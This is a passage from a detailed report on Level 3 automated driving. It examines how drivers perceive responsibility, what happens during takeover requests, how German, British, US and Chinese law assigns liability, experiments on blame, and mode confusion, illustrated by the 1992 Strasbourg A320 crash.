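A machine may have such an effect even without a body. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people with a partner tapped a pad that set off a tone. When people feel they caused an effect, they usually judge it to be closer in time to their action than it was. This distortion disappeared when the partner was a computer, even when participants were convinced they had set off the tone themselves.

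#### Making less effort

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. Several experiments have tested for it among people who check automated equipment, a job much like supervising a Level 2 car.

Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had 46 people perform an operator's tasks in a simulated chemical plant, including monitoring an automated process. Those who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same process checked it less often and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The effect shrank when the researchers said they would track each person's performance and report it back.

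In two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who shared the task of monitoring the automation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so two people together did no better than one. When they expected individual feedback, each performed about as well as someone working alone, and the two together found more failures than one person did.

In both studies the partner who might have caught the failure was human, but Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested a robot in that role in *Lean back or lean in?*. Their 42 participants searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot arm had supposedly inspected the boards and marked what it found. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the task, then missed five. People who checked the boards after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while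 people working alone found 4.2.

The two groups did not differ in how much of each board they searched, how long they took, how much effort they reported or how responsible they felt. The researchers suggest that people beside the robot looked at the boards without paying full attention to them. If so, the same failure in a driver would not show up in eye movements or questionnaire answers. But the evidence is not strong. The published p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic gives about 0.07. People may also have learned to trust the robot because it had made no mistakes for an hour, which is different from feeling less responsible.

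Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch describe an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis in which people packed coloured cotton balls into gift bags. They worked as quickly and accurately with a robot partner as alone, but tended to report making less effort with the robot.

These findings do not transfer neatly to Level 3. Most of the tasks consisted of checking, which Level 3 is designed to let the driver stop doing. Loafing would matter only if it spread to the duties she keeps, such as staying able to notice a takeover request. There is also reason to expect less loafing, because it increases when nobody can tell who contributed what, whereas a car has one driver and can record what she does. It is plausible that people do a little less when a machine could act, but none of the experiments discussed here has shown this for a Level 3 driver.

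### The objection that nothing is diffuse at Level 3

J3016 assigns each duty at Level 3 to one party at a time. Apart from a few unusual cases, such as the brake caliper, the written division of duties is clear. A driver who feels partly responsible for braking has misunderstood that division.

J3016 largely makes clear what the driver and the system are each responsible for, but responsibility can become diffuse even when the allocation is clear. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has a clear duty and may still brake late. One explanation is that people act on the responsibility they perceive. Supporting it requires evidence that drivers' perceptions differ from the allocation and that this difference affects what they do.

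#### Who drivers think is in charge

*Who's in charge?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence on drivers' perceptions. The article has the same title as the Chalmers thesis, and both thesis writers are among its authors. In June 2019, 20 people each drove a modified Volvo for about 90 minutes in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden driver in the back seat took over when the car was supposedly driving itself.

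The car had a Level 2 mode and a Level 4 mode, but no Level 3. At Level 2 the participants had to keep their hands on the wheel and supervise. The Level 4 mode worked only in dense traffic, locked the steering wheel and offered apps such as YouTube on the central screen. When the traffic cleared, it prompted the driver to take over within a minute. Beforehand, the researchers explained in writing and in person what each mode could do and what the driver was responsible for.

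Afterwards, only two of the 20 participants described their responsibility as the researchers had, with the driver responsible at Level 2 and the car at Level 4. Most felt responsible in both modes. Some said this was because they were sitting in the driver's seat, others because they had switched the system on and could switch it off.

In their thesis, Erhardsson and Lidander broke the answers down further, using interviews from what appear to be the same drives. Their figures are therefore not independent evidence, although the thesis counts 19 participants. Of the 17 people who commented on Level 2, 13 felt responsible, two felt partly responsible and two held the system responsible. Of the 18 who commented on Level 4, ten felt responsible, three felt partly responsible and five held the system responsible. About three-quarters were therefore right about Level 2, but only 28% were right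 about Level 4.

Even after careful instruction, drivers' perceptions departed from the allocation, but they typically felt too much responsibility, whereas diffusion would make them feel too little. The four people who felt only partly responsible, or not at all, at Level 2 are better candidates for diffusion. Some participants told Novakazi and colleagues that the car steered so well that they thought they were not needed, and until a warning sounded, many overlooked the icon that meant they should hold the wheel.

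The interview questions can also be misunderstood. The researchers asked "Do you feel responsible at all times?", and someone can answer yes because she expects to be blamed for a crash, even though she knows the car is steering. Novakazi and colleagues recognise that some answers reflected moral or legal accountability. The figure of two out of 20 therefore probably underestimates how many people understood their tasks.

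Drivers' answers about responsibility would be even harder to score at Level 3. Erhardsson and Lidander list a "readiness responsibility", the feeling that one should be ready when the system hands the driving back. This feeling counts as excessive in the Level 4 mode, but a Level 3 driver does have to be ready. A Level 3 driver who says she is "somewhat responsible" may therefore have understood her role better than one who says the car is responsible.

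#### From feeling to acting

The evidence that people who feel more responsible also act more responsibly is weaker. The published analysis covers what participants said, not how they drove, and Erhardsson and Lidander present this link as an assumption. Their tentative explanation is that every driver wants a certain minimum of control over the situation, whether it comes from her or from the system. If the two together seem to provide too little, she watches more closely, steers or switches the system off. If the system seems to provide enough, she may disengage from driving, even where she should not.

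The sketch is sensible, but other results suggest that perceived responsibility is only weakly linked to behaviour. Darley and Latané's students held back from helping when they thought others were present, yet said that the others made no difference. People who inspected after the robot missed more defects than those who worked alone, although they felt just as responsible. The reply to the objection therefore supports only the modest claim that a clear allocation of responsibility on paper does not guarantee that drivers perceive it. How far their perceptions govern their behaviour at Level 3 remains open.

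### Before, during and after a takeover

The division of duties is easy to follow for most of a Level 3 trip, and difficulties arise mainly around the takeover. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, point out that a badly timed transfer can be dangerous, whether a person takes over a task that the system is handling well or the system returns it before the person is ready.

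#### Just before a request

At 08:30, a minute before the takeover request, Ines glances up, sees gaps opening in the traffic, and guesses that the jam is ending. Preparing to drive would be sensible, but the system is still doing all the driving and she isn't required to anticipate its request. If she starts watching the road, she takes on a task she wasn't assigned, and she may not do it thoroughly.

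Merat and Louw describe a simulator study, by Louw and colleagues, of silent failures, in which the system fails without detecting the problem and does not ask the driver to take over. In one drive, meant to represent Level 2, participants monitored the road and read words on roadside signs. In the other, meant to represent Level 3, they also searched for arrows on a screen near the gear lever. After a silent failure in the Level 3 drive, the car left its lane more often than in the Level 2 drive, and participants took longer to regain control and moved their eyes more erratically. Participants in the Level 3 drive still had to read the signs, so they were less free to take their attention off the road than real Level 3 users would be.

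Merat and Louw call a silent failure a case of the automation handing responsibility back to the driver. J3016 supports that reading only if the failure is evident. Otherwise, without a request to intervene, the duty to steer stays with the system even though it has stopped steering. Only the user could act, but she has received no signal that she must. This is closer to a gap in responsibility than to diffusion. Feeling more responsible would help her only if it made her look up, which Level 3 does not require.

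#### During the handover

In the six seconds between the tone at 08:31:00 and Ines gripping the wheel, she and the system have different duties, though it may well feel to her as if they share the driving task. If the car in front brakes at 08:31:04, the system has to respond. Ines may brake as well, or she may wait for the system to do it.

The driver is right to wait only until the system switches off, and she cannot know when she will become responsible unless the car shows her how much time is left. Flemisch and colleagues, whose work Novakazi and colleagues draw on, propose a stricter rule, under which the human may change who is in control but the machine may only suggest a change. A Level 3 system that switches off when its time runs out breaks that rule.

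Flemisch and colleagues also hold that nobody should be responsible for something beyond their ability or authority, as Erhardsson and Lidander explain. A driver who looked up from an e-mail two seconds ago has the authority to drive but may not yet have the ability. Under J3016, the system keeps driving for several seconds to give the driver time to regain that ability, but a slow driver may need longer.

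#### After the driver touches the controls

Merat and Louw question whether people should be able to take back the driving task whenever they ask, as Level 3 users can. They suggest that drivers should have less authority to take control after long periods of automation, and ask whether a system that is working properly should yield to an impaired driver. Their worry is reasonable, but it has to be weighed against the failures that only the user can feel.

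A touch on the steering wheel is also an unclear way for a driver to ask for control. Suppose Ines's knee knocks the wheel at 08:20, while she is typing. One maker's car might ignore the knock, leaving the system with the driving task. Another might switch Level 3 off and give her the whole task while she is looking at a screen. A third might add her push to its own steering, so that both affect the car's path although only the system is responsible for choosing it. She cannot tell from J3016 which response to expect.

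Experience with Level 2 may make it harder for drivers to judge who is responsible. Some participants in the San Francisco study felt that they were competing with the car for control, and took the pull of its steering as a sign that they could disengage, even though Level 2 still required them to supervise. In the Level 4 mode, the wheel was locked, so drivers could not compete with the car over steering, but many still felt responsible for a car they could not steer without first switching the system off.

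## Legal liability and public blame when a Level 3 car crashes

A driver who feels responsible for a car that is driving itself may be worried about what would happen to her after a crash. This worry is reasonable, because an SAE level describes how the maker intended to divide the driving between person and system, and a court does not have to adopt that division.

*Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, an August 2023 JURIST commentary by the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, discusses two American prosecutions for negligent homicide. In California, a Tesla owner pleaded no contest over deaths in a crash that happened with Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, switched on. In Arizona, the safety driver of an Uber robotaxi pleaded guilty to a felony over the death of a pedestrian. Uber classed the robotaxi as Level 4 but had told the safety driver to intervene if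 necessary during testing. In both cases, the prosecutors argued that the human was still ultimately responsible for safety, even though the automation was steering, braking and controlling speed. The robotaxi's higher automation level did not help the safety driver's case.

Both of those people had to watch the road, which a Level 3 user does not have to do while the system is driving. Widen and Koopman think an American court could still treat a Level 3 user the same way, because a Mercedes-Benz owner's manual does not set the limits of criminal law.

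Liability also takes several forms, which may fall on different parties. After one crash, the police may fine somebody for speeding, a prosecutor may bring criminal charges, and the injured may claim damages from an insurer, which may then try to recover the money from the carmaker. A statute can exempt the Level 3 user from fines but leave her open to a claim for damages.

### How laws divide the duty to drive

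The rules compared below differ most in how they treat the seconds between a takeover request and the driver's response. UN Regulation 157 is an international standard for cars with automated lane keeping, and European authorities use it to approve Level 3 systems. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to permit Level 3 driving. Great Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and its government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. China has drafted a revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law.

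| Rules | System engaged | Takeover request pending | Driver back in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | The system must drive and avoid collisions | The system keeps driving, normally for at least 10 seconds | Outside the regulation |
| German Road Traffic Act | The driver may look away but must stay receptive | The driver must take over without undue delay | Ordinary duties of a driver |
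| British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the car drives | The immunity lasts until the transition period ends | Ordinary duties of a driver |
| US states | No uniform rule; a court may hold the user liable | Unsettled | Ordinary duties of a driver |
| Chinese draft law | The maker or importer answers for traffic violations | No specific rule | Ordinary duties of a driver |

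#### While the system is driving

The German Act allows the driver to turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls while an automated system drives, as long as she stays alert enough to take back control. Under the Act, whoever switches the system on and uses it is still the driver, even though she isn't steering.

The British Act goes further. It does not use the SAE levels, but its test for self-driving nearly matches the line between Levels 2 and 3. A car is driving itself if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The person in the driver's seat then becomes the *user-in-charge*. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the company responsible to the regulator is the authorised self-driving entity, typically the maker. The user-in-charge must be fit to drive and keeps duties that have little to do with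 steering, such as insuring the car.

In the United States, liability depends largely on state law. JURIST's commentators wanted state legislatures to settle the question, partly because a Level 3 car would be hard to sell if its buyer could face criminal charges for whatever the system did. They also found no clear answer in existing law on whether the manufacturer would be criminally liable when the user was not, for instance if the system ran a red light and killed someone.

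#### While a takeover request is pending

Under UN Regulation 157, the system must keep driving after it issues a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a controlled stop at least 10 seconds after the request began. A severe failure of the car or the system can justify starting the stop sooner.

The JURIST commentary describes the 10 seconds as a grace period, after which the human is expected to take control. A driver would experience it that way, but the regulation sets conditions for approving a car and does not determine who pays for a crash during or after those 10 seconds. No US state had adopted the regulation when the commentary appeared.

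German law does not set a fixed number of seconds for the driver to resume control. She must do so "without undue delay", which depends on what she could reasonably have done. She must also resume control without any request if she notices, or if obvious circumstances ought to make her notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. This duty is wider than the one in J3016, which covers only evident failures of the vehicle. If heavy snow began to fall while Ines was answering e-mail and the system failed to react, she would not breach her duty under J3016 by carrying on, but a German court might find her at fault.

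Under the British Act, the user's immunity lasts until the end of a transition period, whose length depends on the conditions under which the authorities approve the feature. After that, she is legally responsible for the driving even if she has not touched the wheel. This gives her a definite deadline, but holding her responsible does not make the car any safer if nobody is driving it after it issues a request. The approval rules therefore also have to ensure that the car can deal safely with a user who does not respond.

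The American commentary raises a harder case. A system might request a takeover only after it has steered the car into a position from which no reasonable driver could recover, even with 10 seconds to respond. A rule based only on response time would treat this driver the same as one who had an empty road ahead and kept reading.

#### After the driver has taken over

Once the driver is in control, each of these legal systems applies its ordinary rules to her. In practice, it is hard to prove when she took control. UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off and when it issues a takeover request, and German law requires similar records. A log can show that Ines gripped the wheel at 08:31:06, but not whether she had understood the traffic by then.

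### China's draft law covers violations, not damages

China's draft revision of its road-safety law went to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress for its first reading on 25 August 2026. The public consultation was due to end on 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). A discussion among lawyers in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报) on 20 November, *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, mentions only the first reading, so the text still appears to be a draft.

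According to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer or importer is responsible for handling a traffic violation that occurs while the automated driving function is active. The *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, an unofficial English companion to the draft, explains that a company must prove any claim that the function was unrelated to the violation.

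That rule, in Article 97, covers violations such as running a red light, not who pays for a crash. In *Draft Revision*, an unofficial translation of the full text, the general articles still govern damages. Compulsory insurance pays first. In a collision between two motor vehicles, the party at fault pays the rest, and manufacturers and sellers are liable if a defect caused the crash. The draft does not specify whose fault counts when a system was driving. If Ines's car hit another one while in Level 3, she might have done nothing wrong, and the other driver might have to prove a defect to recover more than the compulsory insurance pays.

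The Supreme People's Court has addressed damages separately, in an opinion on AI disputes that Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) dates to 7 September. According to the lawyer Tian Yongwei's summary in 法治日报, existing civil and traffic law covers crashes of both automated cars and cars with driver assistance. A victim who proves that a defect caused the harm can claim from the maker without proving that the maker was careless. If a defect combines with a driver's mistake, the victim can claim from both the maker and the driver, but Tian gives this rule only for cars with driver assistance. The same problem would arise in a Level 3 car if it requested a takeover late and the driver then took over clumsily.

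A report that a Chinese court held a carmaker 70% liable for a crash was false, so it can't be used to predict how judges will divide liability.

Chinese law is much clearer for Level 2. The Supreme People's Court published guiding cases in February 2026 under which drivers remain fully responsible after switching on driver assistance, as Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports. In one case, a drunk man had fitted a device that defeated the car's driver monitoring and gone to sleep in the passenger seat. The court still treated him as the driver and sentenced him to a month and a half of detention.

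The draft's chapter on automated vehicles contains no rule on pending takeover requests. The system is still driving at that point, so the natural reading is that the function remains active and the maker answers for violations. But 武 (2026), in the Yicai business news article *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*, reports industry concern about systems that switch off just before a crash. Read literally, the draft would apply the ordinary rules as soon as the system switches off, so the driver would answer for a violation half a second later. The Ministry of Public Security still has to write the detailed rules for handling violations and could use them to close this loophole.

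The same article describes GB 44721-2026, a compulsory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that takes effect on 1 July 2027. Cars must meet the standard to enter the market, but it does not cover who compensates a pedestrian after a crash. A car's failure to meet it would presumably still help someone trying to prove a defect.

### A crash four seconds after the request

In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that state statutes distinguish four operational modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Transition rules would then set when primary responsibility for avoiding harm passes from the computer to the human.

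Koopman and Widen (2023), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, propose a legal fiction, the "Computer Driver", which a court could find negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances. For part of the takeover period, the human could not be contributorily negligent as a matter of law. Contributory negligence is an injured person's own carelessness, which reduces or, in a few American states, eliminates the damages they can recover.

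Suppose the car ahead of Ines brakes hard at 08:31:04, four seconds after the takeover request. She has looked up but has not touched the controls. Her car has travelled 67 metres since the request and is still driving itself. It brakes too late and hits the car in front, injuring the other driver's neck and breaking Ines's wrist.

Under Koopman and Widen's proposal, a jury would ask whether an attentive human would have braked in time. If so, the Computer Driver was negligent, and in practice its manufacturer would have to pay. The injured driver would need to show only that the car drove badly, without finding the error in the software. This is a considerable advantage over an ordinary defect claim, which can become a dispute between expensive experts.

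The strength of Ines's own claim depends on how long the protected part of the transition lasts. If a legislature adopted the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157, nobody could hold her delay against her. If it protected only three seconds, her lawyer would have to justify the fourth second of her delay. Widen and Koopman argue that clear limits also matter for the other driver, because without them a manufacturer could use the complexity of the handover to defend itself against victims who deserve compensation.

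A drawback of a fixed period is that it would protect Ines just as much if she had heard the tone and kept typing. The rule would also have to cover the opposite mistake, in which she grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane. If the protection ended as soon as she touched the controls, a driver who tried to respond promptly would be worse off than one who did nothing. The protection should therefore probably last the full period, at least for mistakes that a person could make while still working out what the traffic is doing.

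Under the German Road Traffic Act, the driver in front can claim from the keeper of Ines's car, and so from its insurer, without proving that anyone was careless. Ines is presumed to be at fault as the driver, but she has a good case for rebutting that presumption. The law allowed her to look away, and it would be hard to call four seconds an undue delay when an approved system must normally allow 10. After paying the claim, the insurer can try to recover its money from the manufacturer.

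German law makes it harder for Ines to get compensation for her broken wrist than for the person she hit to get compensation, even though her car was driving itself. The keeper's no-fault liability excludes people who were operating the vehicle, and the Act still counts her as its driver. She would probably have to prove that the car was defective or that the manufacturer was negligent. In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay an insured person who is hurt when a car that is driving itself causes a crash.

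### Blame and the moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for situations in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

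One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions, stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on their errors and gave less weight to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. The pilots did make errors, but Elish argues that the person nearest to the controls attracts blame out of proportion to the control they had.

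Similarly, in a Level 3 takeover, the system may cause the difficulty, but the human's action comes last and is the easiest to see.

#### When both drivers make a mistake

Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues tested how people distribute such blame. In the published study, they presented crash scenarios to almost 5,000 people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. An earlier version, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives detailed scores from three experiments with 2,538 Americans.

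The table shows results from an experiment with 779 people. In the main scenarios, one driver operated the car while a second monitored it and could override the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Other scenarios had only one driver. In a "missed intervention", the first driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian, the second failed to swerve, and the pedestrian died. Each score runs from 0 to 100 and averages two ratings, one for blame and one for having caused the death.

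| Who drove | Who monitored | Blame on the person | Blame on the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Nobody | 76 | 36 |
| Person | Machine | 73 | 49 |
| Machine | Person | 70 | 60 |
| Machine | Nobody | 33 | 76 |

Participants gave a machine that was driving alone a blame score of 76, but gave the same machine 60 for the same mistake when a human monitor also failed. A belief that the machine was less capable did not appear to explain why participants blamed it less than the human, since they rated the two as about equally competent. In a separate experiment on dilemmas, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, the difference in blame between humans and machines disappeared.

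In a "bad intervention", the first driver was on a safe course until the second took over and steered into a pedestrian. Participants put nearly all the blame on the second driver, whether human or machine, so they did not excuse machines in general.

Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers when human and machine both fail, and that regulators may have to set safety standards. The scores give some support to that worry. But jurors hear evidence and legal instructions, and they discuss a case for longer than online participants spend on a short scenario.

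The chart in the 2018 version uses the label "L3" for a car that drives while a human monitors it, and gives Tesla's Autopilot as the example. J3016 classifies that car as Level 2 because the human has to monitor it constantly. Failing to swerve is a breach of the human's duty at Level 2, but would not be at Level 3.

If a Level 3 car hits a pedestrian without having issued a takeover request, the row in which nobody monitored is the better comparison. People who understood Level 3 might then blame its user about as much as they blamed the passenger of a fully automated car, who received a blame score of 33 for doing nothing. If the user had ignored a request for 10 seconds, a score nearer 70 would be less surprising. Both figures are guesses by analogy, since the experiment included no takeover requests. The result for bad interventions applies more directly, because a Level 3 user can also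 grab the wheel from a system that was handling the situation. In the same experiment, the person who did this received a blame score of 83 and the machine received 22.

#### The culpability gap

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) recruited 250 people online. Each read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn, whose car had driven well for a long time before it encountered a critical situation and issued a request for her to take over immediately. She failed to take over, and the car crashed.

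In the five versions, Robyn had been:

- supervising attentively
- looking for a podcast for a few seconds
- wondering briefly about dinner
- reading news articles for a few minutes
- daydreaming about her holidays

Participants rated how able Robyn was to take control, and how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer each were for the crash. They recognised that distraction had made her less able. The published coefficients imply average ability ratings of about 75 out of 100 for the attentive driver, 45 after a short distraction and 37 after a long one.

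Participants blamed Robyn more when she was distracted than when she was attentive, even though distraction made her less capable. It made no significant difference whether she had chosen to read the news or her mind had wandered. In the researchers' model, the car and the manufacturer scored roughly 65 and 56 points lower than her on blame, and none of her distractions shifted blame towards them.

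Beckers and colleagues call this mismatch between blame and ability a *culpability gap*. They rely on Flemisch and colleagues' principle that responsibility should not exceed ability. A driver who makes herself unable to respond arguably deserves blame for doing so. That argument applies to the news articles, but much less to mind-wandering, which long periods of supervision tend to produce whatever the driver intends.

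The experiment has some weaknesses. In the published wording of the holiday story, Robyn is inattentive for "a few seconds", although the researchers classed it as a distraction of minutes. If participants read that version, the comparison between short and long distractions is unreliable. 201 of the 250 participants had never or rarely driven a partially automated car, and their views may change with experience.

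The larger difficulty is again that Robyn had to supervise the car. Many participants justified their scores by saying she should have been watching or had accepted the terms in the car's manual. These reasons would not apply to a Level 3 user reading the news with the maker's permission. Robyn also had to take over at once, whereas a Level 3 system is supposed to give several seconds' notice. A user who wasted that time would deserve more blame than she did.

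Participants knew that the driver could hardly have prevented the crash, but this did not affect how much they blamed the driver. Of the results, this one seems the most likely to apply to Level 3 takeovers. If it does, people will make little allowance for a driver who had four seconds to understand the situation on a motorway. Neither Awad's team nor Beckers's has tested this for a car whose user was allowed to look away from the road.

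#### Meaningful human control

Some researchers want to prevent such gaps by designing systems that stay under *meaningful human control*, which has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, such as a driver's wish to leave more room for a cyclist. The tracing condition requires that responsibility for that behaviour can be traced to at least one human.

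George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to measure how far drivers feel they have meaningful human control. In a simulator at Delft, 24 people repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. The car controlled its own speed and some of the steering. In every automated trial, it failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning, and would have crashed unless the driver steered away.

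The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. In shared control, driver and automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. In traded control, a firm enough push gave the driver full authority, and the automation began to take it back once the driver had relaxed for more than a second. Drivers felt less understood by the car the more their steering conflicted with the automation's. They also complained when the car resisted them or seemed to have different intentions, and they liked gentle guidance that matched what they intended. The researchers regard this as preliminary evidence that their method works and not as a general finding about drivers, which is fair given 24 young participants from one university community.

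George and colleagues studied Level 2, where the driver is the obvious person to whom responsibility can be traced. At Level 3 the driver is allowed to read e-mail, and a collision while she is doing so cannot usefully be traced to her. The tracing condition, which requires an individual human, can then be met only by people further away, such as the engineers who set the operating conditions or the officials who approved them. George and colleagues allow for this, noting that control may be spread among governments, regulators, manufacturers and drivers. The British Act names in advance a company that must answer to the regulator, but a company does not meet the tracing condition because it is not an individual human.

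### Whether clear statutes remove the diffusion

Much of this uncertainty may be temporary. A law that states who is responsible for the driving at each moment could remove the driver's reason to feel half responsible. Cui Dongshu, who heads a Chinese association that tracks passenger-car sales, told Yicai that the draft's greatest merit was that it clearly defined who is responsible. In *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (刘, 2026), a China Youth Daily report, the law professor Zheng Zhifeng argues that it makes little sense to hold the driver responsible for a crash that happened while the system was driving. He expects the draft to ease buyers' worries.

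Some drivers in the San Francisco study were apparently concerned about legal or moral accountability, and an immunity like the one in the British Act addresses the legal part of that concern. Users who trust the immunity have less reason to keep their hands near the controls. A clear rule also gives the maker an incentive to improve the system, since it can no longer expect the driver to bear the cost of a crash.

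But the rule can affect a driver only if she knows it, and telling her may not be enough, as in San Francisco. The public may still blame her even if she is not legally liable. The statutes are clearest about the long periods when one party is plainly driving. For the seconds after a request to take over, Germany has a standard of reasonableness, the Chinese draft has no specific rule, and American law was unsettled when Widen and Koopman wrote.

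## What mode confusion is and how it arises

A driver can know what the law requires in each mode and still do the wrong thing because she is wrong about which mode the car is in. Ines made this mistake at 08:31:20, when she took her foot off the accelerator expecting a Level 2 feature to control the speed, but the feature was off. Psychologists described this kind of error in people using computers long before ordinary cars could steer themselves.

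### From text editors to cockpits

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 slips, or unintended actions. He called one group mode errors, a name that came from early text editors, which had a text mode for writing and a command mode for giving instructions. Typing "edit" in text mode put the word on the page, but in the command mode of one experimental editor it deleted the whole manuscript and then made the deletion impossible to undo.

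The typist in this example chose a sensible action and carried it out correctly, but for a situation that did not exist, so Norman classed mode errors as misjudgements of the situation. He also mentioned autopilots and digital watches, where the meaning of a button or display depends on the mode.

However, the cause of a slip is often unclear. In one of Norman's examples, a man answered his office telephone by bellowing "Come in". This could be a mode error, since the words would suit a knock at the door, but Norman notes that it could also be a strong habit taking over. Researchers face the same uncertainty whenever they try to infer a driver's beliefs from her behaviour.

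The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* describes a mode error as a joint breakdown that requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied the problem in airliners and argued in 1995 that Norman's idea had to be widened. An autopilot can change mode by itself, for instance when it reaches a set altitude, so a pilot, unlike a typist, can go wrong by doing nothing. Pilots therefore need mode awareness, which includes anticipating what the automation will do next. In one of Sarter and Woods's simulator experiments, 13 of 20 airline pilots who had to abort a take-off did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. For cars, *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) includes the driver's own tasks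 and responsibilities in mode awareness.

### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Both pilots were new to the A320, according to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The captain had flown it for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61.

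The captain had prepared for a different approach, but changed his plan when the controller warned of a delay. The new approach required a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which he worked out while briefing the co-pilot.

The autopilot had two modes for controlling a descent. In flight-path-angle mode, the pilot set an angle in degrees, and in vertical-speed mode he set a rate in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and display window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*. The approach needed a descent of about 800 feet per minute, so entering "-33" in vertical-speed mode would make the aircraft descend about four times as fast as needed.

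The last minute went as follows, in Universal Time:

- **18:19:39.** The aircraft leaves level flight at about 5,000 feet, almost certainly in vertical-speed mode.
- **18:19:56.** The wheels lock down. The needle showing vertical speed reaches the end of its scale and turns amber.
- **18:20:00.** The descent settles at about 3,300 feet per minute.
- **18:20:09.** The captain notices that the aircraft is flying too fast and begins to extend the airbrakes. Nothing on the recordings suggests that he wonders why.
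- **18:20:21.** The captain remarks that they will have to watch the descent. The co-pilot is talking about how well the aircraft is lined up with the runway.
- **18:20:36.** An automatic voice calls out "two hundred", the height above the ground in feet.
- **18:20:37.** The aircraft hits the mountain. Neither pilot has tried to stop the descent.

The inquiry found that the engines were working and that the aircraft had not lost aerodynamic control. It could not determine why the autopilot was descending so fast, and it left several explanations open.

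One explanation, which the inquiry considered "quite probable", was that the captain believed flight-path-angle mode was active. He might have forgotten to change modes, or pressed an identical button nearby that switched the altitude display between feet and metres. The inquiry also considered it "quite probable" that he knew vertical-speed mode was active but set 33 from memory because he had briefed 3.3. It considered a fault in the autopilot's control panel "not very probable". Only one panel in 1.4 million flying hours was known to have had a fault that corrupted the value a pilot had set.

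Of the two explanations rated "quite probable", only the first involves mode confusion. In the second, the captain knew the mode but was mistaken about the number, which he set from memory. A faulty mode button could also have led to mode confusion, because the captain would have believed that pressing it had changed the mode. At one point the FAA summary reports that the investigators thought a wrong-mode selection "highly probable", a stronger phrase than the official wording. The crash is therefore good evidence that the A320's controls made mode confusion easy, but it does not prove that mode confusion occurred on that flight.

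In every explanation the inquiry kept, the pilots failed to notice the descent for almost a minute. They were concentrating on the aircraft's lateral position. The digits in the window were three times as large as the letters showing the mode. Air Inter had not fitted a ground-proximity warning, and the two pilots were communicating badly. After the accident, the display was changed to show vertical speed in full, as "-3300".

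Incident reports suggested that pilots made this kind of mode error, and took some time to notice it, about once in every 100,000 flying hours. At that rate, A320 crews would have done so about 14 times by the end of 1992, usually without crashing.

### Mode confusion and similar problems

Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode the driver believes is active and the mode that is actually active. It is a state of mind, so it can last for some time without visible effect. If Ines believed from 08:31:06 that Level 2 was on, she was confused for 14 seconds before she did anything wrong.

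Researchers use several other terms for problems that can look the same from outside. The table separates them.

| Term | Does the driver know the active mode? | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | No | She believes another mode is active | After the takeover, Ines thinks that Level 2 is on |
| Mode error | No | She acts to suit the mode she believes in | She takes her foot off the accelerator |
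| Role confusion | Yes | She misjudges her duties in that mode | A driver knows that Level 2 is on but thinks she may read |
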